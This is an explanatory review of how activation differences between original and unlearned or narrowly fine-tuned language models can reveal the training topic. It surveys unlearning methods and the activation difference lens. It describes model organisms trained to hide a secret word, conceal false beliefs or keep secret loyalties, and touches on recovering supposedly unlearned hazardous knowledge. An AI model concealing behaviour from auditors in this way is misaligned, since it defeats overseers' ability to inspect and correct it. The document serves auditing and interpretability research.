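# Reading the forgotten topic from activation differences between original and unlearned language models

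## Two models, one text, and the difference between their activations

Machine unlearning is further training that aims to make a language model lose chosen knowledge and keep the rest. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, give the usual reasons for it: models can repeat private data and passages from copyrighted books, privacy laws in Europe and California give people a right to have their data deleted, and a model that knows a lot of biology might help someone build a weapon. The training starts from an original model and produces an unlearned model, which has the same architecture but somewhat different weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It uses two collections of text. The forget set contains the knowledge to remove, and the retain set represents everything the model should keep doing.

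Now take someone who holds both models but has never seen the forget set. Can that person say what the training removed?

The original model alone does little to identify the forgotten topic, because it knows about far too many things. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point about image generators in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*. A provider might erase a few people's identities for privacy, but the original model's ability to draw them doesn't reveal which people the provider picked. Someone questioning the unlearned model has to guess the topic first, and even a good guess doesn't settle whether the knowledge was removed, since a model that won't give an answer may still encode it. *Compared to What?* (2026) cites several studies that recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge with adversarial prompts, a few steps of fine-tuning, or probes, which are small classifiers that read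 a model's internal state. That is a reason to examine the internal states of both models directly on the same text.

### Layers, the residual stream and activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result back. With $h_\ell$ for the vector that enters layer $\ell$, and with some normalisation steps left out, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write this as

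$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + \text{attn}(h_\ell) + \text{ffn}\big(h_\ell + \text{attn}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The running sum is the residual stream, a view of these models that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token has its own stream, which *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes as the shared channel through which components in different layers pass information to each other. After the last layer, the model converts the stream's vector into a score for every possible next token. Below, "activation" means the residual-stream vector at one layer for one token.

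Run the same text $x$ through both models, and the activation difference at layer $\ell$ and token position $j$ is

$$\delta_{\ell,j}(x) = h^{\text{unlearned}}_{\ell,j}(x) - h^{\text{original}}_{\ell,j}(x).$$

The notation follows *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), where the later model can be any fine-tuned model. That paper belongs to model diffing, the study of what changed inside a model by comparing it with an earlier version. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), a paper on removing hidden trigger phrases from models, calls the same difference a "model shift" and computes it at the last token, separately for attention heads and feed-forward blocks.

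With invented numbers and a stream only three numbers wide, two tokens might look like this:

| Token | Original | Unlearned | Difference δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "virus", in a microbiology paper | (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) | (0.5, −1.0, 3.5) | (−1.5, 0, 3.0) |
| "soil", in a gardening column | (0.4, 1.2, −0.3) | (0.4, 1.3, −0.1) | (0, 0.1, 0.2) |

The first difference has length 3.35 and the second 0.22, so training changed the activations about fifteen times as much on the microbiology token. That would interest someone who already suspected microbiology, but it is less helpful to someone who didn't, because the coordinates have no labels and a rise of 3.0 in the third one doesn't identify the topic as virology. Linking the direction of a difference to a topic requires another tool, such as the activation difference lens, which averages differences over the opening tokens of unrelated text and translates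 the average into words, or a crosscoder, which describes both models' activations with one shared list of features.

Subtracting activations makes sense because the unlearned model is a modified copy of the original, so the third number in an activation vector, for example, means roughly the same thing in both. Subtraction would generally fail for exact unlearning, the subject of *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, in which the developer retrains from scratch without the unwanted data, because networks that start from different random weights can't be expected to use their coordinates in the same way. Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, and the methods below all adjust an existing one.

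The additive structure of the stream also constrains where a difference can be. From one layer to the next,

$$\delta_{\ell+1} = \delta_\ell + \Delta\text{attn}_\ell + \Delta\text{ffn}_\ell,$$

where the last two terms are the changes in what the two blocks add. Before the first layer whose weights the training altered, both terms are zero and so is δ, on every text. After it, even layers with untouched weights can contribute, since they now receive different input.

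It is easier to investigate what an activation difference is about than a weight difference, because an activation difference is computed on a particular text. Deng and colleagues call a plain comparison of weights intuitive but inconclusive, because different weight matrices act on different kinds of input, so a change in one of them does not map straightforwardly onto a concept. Their own method starts from weight differences, but it has to run words through the model to find out what each altered matrix receives.

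### What unlearning training rewards

Most unlearning methods minimise a sum of two terms, which *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2026) gives in general form as a forget loss plus λ times a retain loss. The forget loss is small when the model performs badly, in some specified sense, on the forget set. The retain loss is small when the model still performs well on the retain set, and λ sets its weight relative to the forget loss.

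**Gradient ascent** is the oldest recipe here and still, according to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), one of the most widely adopted. Ordinary training raises the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that a model with weights θ gives to a text $y$ after a prompt $x$. Gradient ascent runs this backwards on the forget set. With a retain term, the loss is

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

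The first part rewards making forget-set text improbable, and the second rewards keeping retain-set text probable. The first reward has no upper limit. Cutting a probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 increases it as much as cutting one from 1 to 0.01, so training keeps lowering the text's probability long after the model has stopped producing it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. In their tests of gradient ascent without a retain term, general performance soon dropped to zero and the model wrote gibberish. A retain term did not reliably prevent the damage. When the task was to forget 1% of a set of invented author biographies, forgetting peaked at the sixth training step with or without the term, and then got drastically worse.

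Some retain terms compare the model with its original version rather than with the text. *Beyond Forgetting* uses either the squared difference between the two models' log-probabilities or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

**Negative Preference Optimization (NPO)** is the remedy that Zhang, Lin and colleagues propose. It borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer, and keeps only the worse one. The forget-set text plays that part:

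$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

usually with the same retain term added. NPO rewards a low probability relative to the one the original model gave, and the 1 inside the logarithm supplies the floor. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes it as a stabilised gradient ascent, and the gradient bears this out: it is the gradient-ascent gradient with each example multiplied by

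$$W = \frac{2\pi_\theta^\beta}{\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\text{orig}}^\beta}.$$

At the start, the two models assign the example the same probability and W is 1. Once that probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, W is about 0.02 if β = 1, so the example barely changes the model. With β = 0.1, W is still 0.77, and as β goes to zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified logistic model, the weights move away from their starting point linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

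Unlearning can be hard to detect from a model's outputs, because they don't always turn into gibberish. On the author biographies, a model unlearned with NPO and a retain term gave fluent but wrong answers in the same sentence patterns as the right ones.

**Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU)** comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, a paper on removing knowledge relevant to weapons. Its loss is about activations and leaves output probabilities out entirely:

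$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\big\| h^{\text{unlearned}}_\ell(x) - c\,u \big\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\big\| h^{\text{unlearned}}_\ell(x) - h^{\text{original}}_\ell(x) \big\|^2.$$

Here $u$ is a random unit vector that stays fixed during training, $c$ sets how far along $u$ the target lies, α weights the retain term and ℓ is a layer the developer picks. On forget-set text, the loss pulls activations towards the arbitrary point $cu$. The retain term is the average squared length of δ on the retain set, so RMU trains the activation difference towards zero there. In gradient ascent and NPO, by contrast, δ is a by-product of changes to the output.

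Li and colleagues also describe a variant called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT). They run two prompts through the original model, one addressing it as a novice at some keyword such as "bioterrorism" and the other as an expert, and subtract the expert activation from the novice activation. CUT's forget term is smallest when δ on forget-set text equals a multiple of the resulting vector. The difference CUT trains toward therefore depends on the topic, whereas RMU's $u$ is unrelated to any topic. Whether the topic can be read from a difference may thus depend a good deal on the unlearning method.

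Li and colleagues used biology papers from PubMed and computer-security documents from GitHub as the forget set, and Wikipedia text as the retain set. CUT lowered the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model's score on their multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing scores 25%. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But its scores on ordinary virology and computer security also dropped sharply, while its scores on college biology and college computer science held up.

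### Detecting, testing a candidate, naming

Because of such damage, the question "what did the training remove?" can have two answers: what the developer tried to remove and what the model lost. Some versions of the question are also much harder than others.

Detection means determining whether a model has undergone unlearning. Chen and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the outputs of original and unlearned models, and they report over 90% accuracy even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten material. A correct classification need not identify the forgotten topic.

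Testing a candidate means determining whether a given text or topic was an unlearning target. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) built FUMA, a benchmark for this task, in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*. They make a model unlearn a single question-and-answer pair, then give an attacker the unlearned model and a list of questions to rank, exactly one of which was the target. When GPT-4 read the unlearned model's answers to five candidate questions, it picked the target 22.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

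FUMA's attacker does not have the original model, though. The benchmark defines successful unlearning as changing the answer to the target question while leaving the answers to neighbouring questions alone. Anyone with both models could therefore put every candidate to each of them and see which answer changed. Unlearning is less precise in practice, and Deng and colleagues warn that changes in output cannot reliably separate the concepts a provider targeted from those it affected by accident. Still, having both models makes candidates much easier to test, which helps only if the right one is on the list.

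Naming means stating the topic without a list to choose from. The boundary between naming and testing is a little blurry, because a long enough list is almost like having no list. Deepak and colleagues also ran an attack that ranked topics first, then ranked the questions under the top three, across 2,878 questions in all. Deng and colleagues search a vocabulary of ordinary words. Both searches still fail if the set they search doesn't contain the answer.

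The forgotten topic can also be named at different levels of detail. For the forget set of Li and colleagues, "biology" would be the broad field, "virology" a subfield, and the particular laboratory methods described in the papers the specific facts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* similarly separates the broad objective of a model's fine-tuning from its specific details. The level of detail matters when judging any claim of success, because "biology" is correct but nearly useless to someone who wants to know which facts are gone.

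### Who holds both models, and what they want to know

Developers have both the original and the unlearned model, and an outside auditor has them if the developer grants access. Anyone can get them once both sets of weights are public. Deng and colleagues assume this last case, in which a publisher erases some concepts from an open model and releases the edited weights without naming those concepts.

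Partial access is also possible. Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to ordinary users and the original to approved ones, such as virologists. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* considers a setting where both models' output scores are exposed. Neither arrangement gives users activations unless the provider releases them, so computing δ normally requires the weights.

A developer or auditor mostly wants to check what an unlearning run changed. For example, *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) ran the same inputs through a model before and after unlearning and measured the cosine similarity of the activations at each layer (1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles). The similarity stayed very high for the first two-thirds of the layers, then dropped. The paper concludes that the training mainly altered how the model turns knowledge into output and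 left the knowledge itself largely in place. Cosine similarity is limited evidence for this, because it measures how far the activations turned but doesn't identify what they represented before. Still, a developer who had promised deletion would want to know that the knowledge may remain.

Others want to learn what someone wanted removed from the model. Deepak and colleagues point out that knowing this can expose sensitive training data and the internal policies of the company that made the model. Deng and colleagues add the more practical motive that existing attacks for recovering erased content generally assume the attacker knows what to look for, but a provider may keep the list of erased content private.

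## What narrow fine-tuning leaves in activations on unrelated text

Someone who doesn't know the forgotten topic can't choose a text about it to run through the two models. The activation difference lens (ADL) avoids this problem because it works on ordinary web text unrelated to the training. Julian Minder and colleagues introduced it in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (ICLR 2026). They studied narrow fine-tuning (further training on text about a single subject), not unlearning. They found that narrow fine-tuning changes a model's activations even on unrelated text, and that simple tools can read the subject of the training from the change. For a fine-tuned model, the "original model" is the model before fine-tuning.

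### Averaging the difference over many texts

Minder and colleagues run 10,000 pieces of web text through both models. From each text they keep only the activations for the first five tokens, at the middle layer, where they expect the richest representations. They subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the results separately for each position:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} \delta_{\ell,j}(x_i), \qquad j = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.$$

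Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the differences at one position on three texts are (0.3, −0.1, 1.1), (−0.2, −0.3, 0.9) and (0.2, −0.2, 1.0). Their average is (0.1, −0.2, 1.0). Averaging tends to cancel whatever depends on the individual text, so the result estimates the constant offset, which is present whatever the text is about.

The activation difference at the first position may be the same for every text, leaving no variation between texts to cancel. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Gemma 3 1B starts every text with the same special marker, so the difference at that marker is identical for all 10,000 texts.

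The change on unrelated text is usually much smaller than the change on text about the training subject. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) measured both in models trained to play a guessing game while hiding a secret word, with 20 such models for each of four original models. On a squared-distance scale where 1 is the typical spread between neutral prompts in the original model, the median change was between 0.09 and 0.18 on neutral prompts and between 0.26 and 0.72 on prompts about the game. ADL reads the change on unrelated text, so it uses only a minor part of the training's effect.

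### Logit lens, Patchscope and steering

The five averaged vectors are still unlabelled lists of numbers. ADL has three ways of turning them into something readable.

The first is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020. A language model ends by normalising the residual-stream vector and multiplying it by a matrix $W_U$ with one row per token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score. The logit lens applies this last step to a vector from the middle of the model, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

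$$p = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(\bar\delta_j)\big),$$

where softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Take the average (0.1, −0.2, 1.0) from above, leave out the normalisation, and imagine a vocabulary of three tokens whose rows are (0.2, −0.5, 1.5) for "cake", (1.0, 0.3, 0.1) for "the" and (−0.4, 0.9, −0.6) for "bridge". The scores are 1.62, 0.14 and −0.82, and the probabilities about 76%, 17% and 7%. The readout would be "cake".

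A weakness of the logit lens is that it skips the remaining layers. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that only the last layers have to store a concept along the direction that $W_U$ maps to the matching word. A middle layer can store it along another direction, which later layers rotate, amplify and mix with others. The three authors also tried replacing the logit lens with a version that approximates the remaining layers by a single matrix. With ADL, this moved the relevant word up the list for some of their test models but not for others.

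Patchscope instead uses the model's later layers. Minder and colleagues give the fine-tuned model a short prompt that repeats each of three words after an arrow ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends with a question mark. They replace the middle-layer activation at the question mark with $\lambda\bar\delta_j$, a scaled copy of the averaged difference. The later layers process this vector as if it came from a token. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to predict a word that corresponds to the vector.

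The result depends heavily on λ. Minder and colleagues first rescale the difference to the average norm of the fine-tuned model's activations at that layer, ignoring the first three tokens because their activations often have unusually large norms. They then try 30 values of λ between 0.5 and 200 and have GPT-5-mini pick the one whose tokens are most coherent in meaning. Words in the prompt can also leak into the output, so they use three prompts with different words and keep only tokens that rank in the top 16,384 for all three.

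Picking the most coherent of 30 lists favours lists that look like a topic, whether or not the vector encodes one. GPT-5-mini isn't told the training subject when it chooses, which helps, but the lists still need to be compared with those the same tool produces from other vectors.

Steering, the third readout, produces whole passages of text. Minder and colleagues add $\alpha\bar\delta_j$ to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token while it generates an answer. These activations already contain the offset, so steering amplifies it. They use binary search between 0 and 100 to find the largest α that keeps the text coherent. At each strength, GPT-5-nano must rate at least eight of ten samples as coherent. They repeat the search on two more prompts and use the average α.

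### Two examples: cake and cats

One test model was made by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each. The documents all presented false baking advice as standard practice: baking at 450°F, using butter straight from the freezer, adding a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract, and putting the hot cake in the freezer to cool.

Minder and colleagues computed the averaged differences on web text and ran Patchscope. "Culinary" ranked first, with about half the probability. Other tokens near the top were "masterful" and the Korean words for "you", "art" and "science". When they asked the steered model for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote the title "Science in a Glass" and then a cake-baking method. An AI agent that studied these readouts concluded that the fine-tuning was about technical culinary instruction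 with scientific vocabulary. The agent was right about the subject and style of the documents, but its description of the tips themselves was little more specific than "thermal techniques", and its answer scored 3 out of 5.

In the second example, researchers had fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B only on sequences of numbers that gave it a preference for cats, an effect known as subliminal learning. Patchscope put about 95% of the probability on an arrow, presumably an echo of the prompt's format, but "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were all in the top ten. The steered joke about the barista included the phrase "a cozy cat coffee". The agent's answer scored 5.

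In this case, ADL therefore recovered what the model had learned from the training text, not the text itself. What the model learned is arguably more useful to know, but this result comes from only one model.

### The 33 test models

Minder and colleagues applied ADL to 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known property so that detection methods can be scored. They cover four families of training and seven original models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen series, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The table lists the families, along with the lowest and highest useful scores in the grading rubric. A score of 1 always means the answer contains no valid information.

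| Family | What the training did | Models | Enough for a 2 | Needed for a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | Implanted false claims about one of five subjects | 20 | The rough topic | Over 75% of the key facts in general terms, and at least 25% exactly |
| Emergent misalignment | Taught harmful advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, which also causes wider misbehaviour | 6 | The rough topic, or that the advice is peculiar | The topic, and a clear warning that the training was unsafe and may have misaligned the model |
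| Subliminal learning | Gave the model a liking for cats through number sequences | 1 | Any mention of animals | A love of the specific animal |
| Taboo | Taught the model to give hints about a word without revealing it | 6 | A guess in the area of the word | Both the guessing game and the word |

The false claims concern cake baking, a Kansas vote on abortion, a comment that programmers supposedly use to escape code review, the approval of a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and Roman concrete. Each set of claims was used to fine-tune four different models. Each of the three kinds of harmful advice and the three taboo words (smile, leaf and gold) was used to fine-tune two. So there are 12 distinct things to find across the 33 organisms, and success on one cake-baking model makes success on another less surprising.

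To score the word lists, Minder and colleagues took the top 20 Patchscope tokens at each position. GPT-5-mini, this time given a description of the training and the most common words in the training data, marked each token as relevant or not. At the best of the five positions, it marked between 20% and 80% of the tokens as relevant. The pattern was the same but weaker with the logit lens.

Minder and colleagues made the same measurement on the average activations of the original model alone and of the fine-tuned model alone, and found far fewer relevant tokens. This comparison was needed because λ was chosen for coherence, and it also shows that having both models matters. Most of the organisms were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. When they retrained three models on three of the false subjects by adjusting all the weights, the trace became slightly stronger.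 The one exception to the need for both models was the retrained Gemma 3 1B, where they could read relevant tokens directly from the fine-tuned model's own activations.

For steering, they used a separate model to turn each text into a vector and compared the steered answers with the training data in meaning. Steered answers were much closer to the training data than unsteered answers to the same prompts. They left out the cat model because its training data is lists of numbers, which an essay about cats doesn't resemble.

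### An agent that has to name the training objective

A list containing six relevant words is useful only if someone can tell which six are relevant. Minder and colleagues therefore gave the readouts to an investigator agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the fine-tuning without a list of candidates, which is the task called naming earlier.

The agent received the logit lens and Patchscope tokens for all five positions, plus one steered and one unsteered answer to each of 20 everyday prompts. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. For comparison, a second agent without ADL received the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could also query both models. GPT-5-mini used the rubric to score each description against the true objective, and Minder and colleagues averaged the scores over five runs.

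| Agent | Queries allowed | Scored 2 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 5 | 91% of organisms | 30% |
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent scored at least a 2 on an impressive 91% of organisms, but a 2 only requires getting the general area right. In the rubric's example, a model is trained on documents about why productivity rose at Mercedes, and "business strategy" would earn a 2. The agent did not reach a 4 on 70% of organisms. For the synthetic documents, a 4 requires about a quarter of the key facts in general terms or a tenth of them exactly.

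Minder and colleagues also say that ADL makes the agent over 30 times better at identifying specific details. That ratio compares 30% with 1%, and it is unstable because the 1% is so close to zero. (One organism in 33 would be 3%, so the 1% presumably counts individual runs.) When they repeated the experiment once with a weaker agent, GPT-5-chat, the figures were 60% and 6%, a smaller but still large tenfold advantage.

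ADL's contribution varied by family. With ADL, the agent identified the love of cats without querying the model. For the models trained on harmful advice, the readouts alone revealed the bad training data or odd behaviour in three of six cases. ADL was least necessary for the taboo models, because they describe their guessing game when asked, and the agent did very well on them without ADL.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues reran part of this experiment on the three harmful-advice versions of Qwen 2.5 7B. The agent with ADL and no queries averaged 3.55, while an agent with five queries and no ADL averaged 1.80. They reused the existing evaluation pipeline, so the rerun supports the result but doesn't test whether the scoring is sound.

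Most of the information was already in the activation readouts, since letting ADL's agent ask the models five questions instead of none raised the share of organisms with a score of 2 or more only from 82% to 91%. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which reads fine-tuning objectives from a crosscoder and reaches similar scores, attributes ADL's edge in some settings to the agent's ability to guess a topic and then ask the models about it. That is probably true of individual cases.

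*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of its four authors with the ADL paper, poses a stronger challenge because its method doesn't use activations. On unrelated text, the method subtracts the original model's next-token scores from the fine-tuned model's, finds the tokens that rose most at each position, and ranks tokens by how often they appear among them. On the synthetic-document organisms, it surfaced more relevant tokens than ADL and gave the agent better scores. An auditor who only wants to name a fine-tuning topic may therefore need only the two models' output scores, not their activations.

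Agents without access to a model's internals can do better than they did in Minder and colleagues' comparison. *AuditBench* (2026) tested an investigator agent on 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that the models don't reveal when asked. Tools that read internal states sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used other models to generate varied prompts for the target. Models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour were also harder to investigate than those trained on synthetic documents. Of Minder and colleagues' 33 organisms, 20 were trained on synthetic documents, so their overall percentages may be weighted towards the easier kind.

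### Other layers, positions and starting points

The middle layer is a compromise between relevant token lists and effective steering. Minder and colleagues tested four depths in two models, on three of the false subjects. Token lists became more relevant with depth and were best at the last layer, but steering got worse after the middle. The token lists' relevance at the last layer fits with Kocher and colleagues' success with output scores, which the model computes directly from that layer.

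The best token position depended on the model and on what it had learned. Minder and colleagues measured the trace up to the 128th token for the synthetic-document organisms and found that later positions still carried some information, but generally less. When they gave the agent readouts from only one position, its scores were similar across the first few positions and varied more at later ones. Someone using ADL on an unknown model therefore has to look at several positions, as the agent did. The 20% to 80% figure, by contrast, depends on knowing which position was best.

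Minder and colleagues also subtracted the activations of the base model instead of those of the chat model that each organism was fine-tuned from. The difference then contains all of the chat training as well as the narrow fine-tuning. The trace was weaker, but across the five false subjects and two model series the agent scored about as well as before. It seems that someone who has only an earlier version of a fine-tuned model can still learn what the latest round of training was about, at least if that round was narrow.

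### Broader fine-tuning leaves much less

By contrast, when Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of three models, they found no clear difference between the readouts from the subtraction and those from the individual models. The only exception was one position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the grader marked seven Chinese phrases as relevant, including "under the circumstance" and "on the basis of". Without the training data, nobody can tell whether these phrases reflect it.

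This result is a little hard to interpret because helpfulness, unlike cake baking, has no obvious vocabulary. Chat training would therefore be hard to detect by searching for topic words, even if the offset were large. This objection applies less to the steering test, which compares whole texts and gave no clear result either. But Minder and colleagues didn't have the companies' training data, so they used a public chat dataset instead.

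They then looked at a middle case, using three versions of Qwen2.5 VL 3B, a model that handles images as well as text. Other researchers had adapted these versions to biomedical pictures, food pictures and satellite images for practical use, and the training examples were less alike than those for the organisms. Relevant tokens almost disappeared, but steering still pulled the output slightly towards the training data. The agent with ADL and no queries clearly beat the agent with 50 queries and no ADL.

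Allowing the ADL agent five queries lowered its scores here to roughly the level of the agents without ADL. It often mentioned the right answer after reading the ADL results, then lost track of it while talking to the models. It couldn't send images, so it described imaginary ones, and both models responded to these in much the same way. Sending "Tell me about this image" with no image attached would often have been enough, because the adapted model tended to describe something from its training domain, while the original pointed out that the image was missing.

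Training a model on many objectives doesn't always hide them. Kocher and colleagues applied their output-score method to a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer and was then trained to conceal them. Tokens such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language) pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. This was not a test of ADL, and they argue that ADL needs a more prominent signal than their method does.

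Minder and colleagues use the contrast between narrow and broad training mainly to warn other researchers that narrowly trained model organisms may be unrealistically easy to read. Many safety studies use such organisms as stand-ins for models that acquired a bad property in ordinary training. Minder's group attributes the trace to overfitting on data that all shares one subject, and found that mixing in unrelated text weakens it. Their scores may therefore not predict results for other kinds of training. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that ADL can fail on a narrowly trained model too, if the training penalises the model for departing from the original on ordinary text.

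### How far to trust the scores

Language models do most of the judging in these experiments. They choose the Patchscope scale and the steering strength, mark tokens as relevant, investigate the models and grade the answers. Minder and colleagues list this among their limitations and reran the main steps with models from other companies. They report agreement between graders as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

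| Judgement | Agreement between three graders |
|---|---|
| Score for the agent's description | 0.81 |
| Whether a token is relevant | 0.65 |
| Best Patchscope scale | 0.55 |

The 91% and 39% figures come from the description scores, which are the most robust. GPT-5-mini marked more tokens as relevant than the other two graders did, so using either of them would have given a lower range than 20% to 80%. With all three graders, however, the activation difference yielded many more relevant tokens than either model's activations alone. Graders from different companies could still share errors that agreement figures can't detect.

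A smaller problem is that some of the instructions to these graders and agents contain examples close to the test cases. The instructions for choosing a Patchscope scale use "bake", "cake" and "oven" as an example of a coherent list. Those for judging relevance use the false story about the ALS drug, which is one of the five implanted subjects. The agents, with and without ADL, read a sample answer about medication advice, which is similar to the bad medical advice that two of the organisms had learned. These examples may have improved the results for a few organisms, but they can't explain those for the cat model or the Kansas vote. The medication example also doesn't explain the gap between the agents with and without ADL, because both kinds read it.

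Minder and colleagues also say that they don't know what produces the trace, or the full range of conditions under which it appears. This is the most serious limit for unlearning, because each of the 33 organisms had something added to it, such as a set of false facts, a habit of giving bad advice, a fondness for cats or a secret word, and none had knowledge removed. The readouts suit additions well, since the logit lens and Patchscope list the tokens that a vector makes more likely, and steering makes a model write more of what it has learned. The experiments don't include gradient ascent or NPO, which train a model to make certain text less likely, or RMU, which pushes activations towards a random point.

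## Whether the fine-tuning result carries over to unlearning

No one appears to have published a run of the activation difference lens on an unlearned model and its original. The reason to expect it to work there is an argument by extension from narrow fine-tuning, and the argument needs five things to be true:

1. Unlearning trains on a narrow set of texts.
2. Training on narrow text rewards a constant offset.
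3. A loss that penalises knowledge also rewards one.
4. The retain term doesn't remove it.
5. Someone can read the topic from what remains.

Many forget sets are narrow, and there is fairly good evidence that narrow training rewards a constant offset in the activations. The effect of a forget loss and a retain term on that offset depends on the unlearning method. Under gradient ascent and NPO, the offset may well point away from the topic, in which case the lens has to be applied to the negated offset.

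### Which forget sets are narrow

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that usually go by the same name. It uses "untraining" for removing the influence of particular training examples, and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. A forget set for a concept is almost inevitably narrow, because all its texts concern one subject. Untraining may involve more varied texts. If a thousand customers ask a company to delete their emails, for example, the emails may have no common subject for an offset to encode.

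Common test sets fall in between. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses three forget sets, which cover hazardous biology, computer security, and twentieth-century events with their dates. The biology and security sets each have a single subject, much like the cake-baking documents. The dated events share a format more than a subject, so an offset might encode something like "historical dates" without identifying any particular event.

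Minder and colleagues measured the narrowness of training data by averaging the similarity in meaning between pairs of texts. This average was lower for the image models adapted to practical domains than for the other models they tested, and the trace was also weaker in those image models. A developer, but not an outsider, could compute the same average for a forget set.

Forget sets can also be small, and unlearning runs can be short. The false-fact models were trained on 40,000 documents, whereas gradient ascent on the invented author biographies produced the best forgetting at the sixth training step. When Minder and colleagues used fewer documents for two of the false subjects, both the trace and the model's belief in the false facts weakened. A short unlearning run might therefore leave a weak offset even when its forget set is as narrow as possible.

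### Why narrow training rewards a constant offset

Minder and colleagues think the offset is a form of overfitting. Every document in the training set is about cake, so the model can lower its loss by representing "cake" all the time. That would be a mistake on a text about tax law, but the training set contains no such text, so training doesn't correct it.

They tested this by removing the offset and measuring the damage. They ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side on the same text. At every token, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along the averaged difference $\bar\delta$ with the matching part from the original model:

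$$\tilde h^{\text{ft}} = P\,h^{\text{orig}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}.$$

The matrix $P$ keeps the component of a vector along $\bar\delta$ and discards the rest, and $I - P$ does the opposite. If $\bar\delta$ pointed exactly along the third coordinate, the formula would copy the third number from the original model and leave the others alone. The causal effect is the change in the fine-tuned model's prediction loss:

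$$\Delta = L(\text{with } \tilde h^{\text{ft}}) - L(\text{with } h^{\text{ft}}).$$

A positive Δ means the model predicts worse without its offset. If the offset is overfitting, Δ should be positive on the fine-tuning documents and negative on web text.

The experiment covered Qwen3 1.7B, a Llama 3.2 model and Gemma 3 1B, with results averaged over three of the false subjects. For comparison, Minder and colleagues repeated the replacement along 64 other directions, each the difference between the original model's activations at two random tokens in chat data. They avoided purely random vectors because most of them may have little effect on the later layers.

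| | Fine-tuning documents | Web text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Loss rises | Loss falls |
| Llama 3.2 | Loss rises | Loss falls |
| Gemma 3 1B | Loss rises, well above the comparison directions | Loss rises slightly, about as much as for the comparison directions |

Minder and colleagues attribute the Gemma result to how much fine-tuning had changed that model. When two models differ that much, copying activations from one to the other along almost any direction causes some harm, and the comparison directions did have larger effects in Gemma. This explanation is plausible, but the prediction about web text still held in only two of the three models.

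The rise in loss on the fine-tuning documents is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the replacement removes everything along $\bar\delta$, including what varies from text to text. A cake direction probably responds more strongly to a recipe than to a news story, so removing it from recipes would raise the loss even if its constant part did nothing useful. The fall in loss on web text is stronger evidence, since the offset seems only to hurt predictions there.

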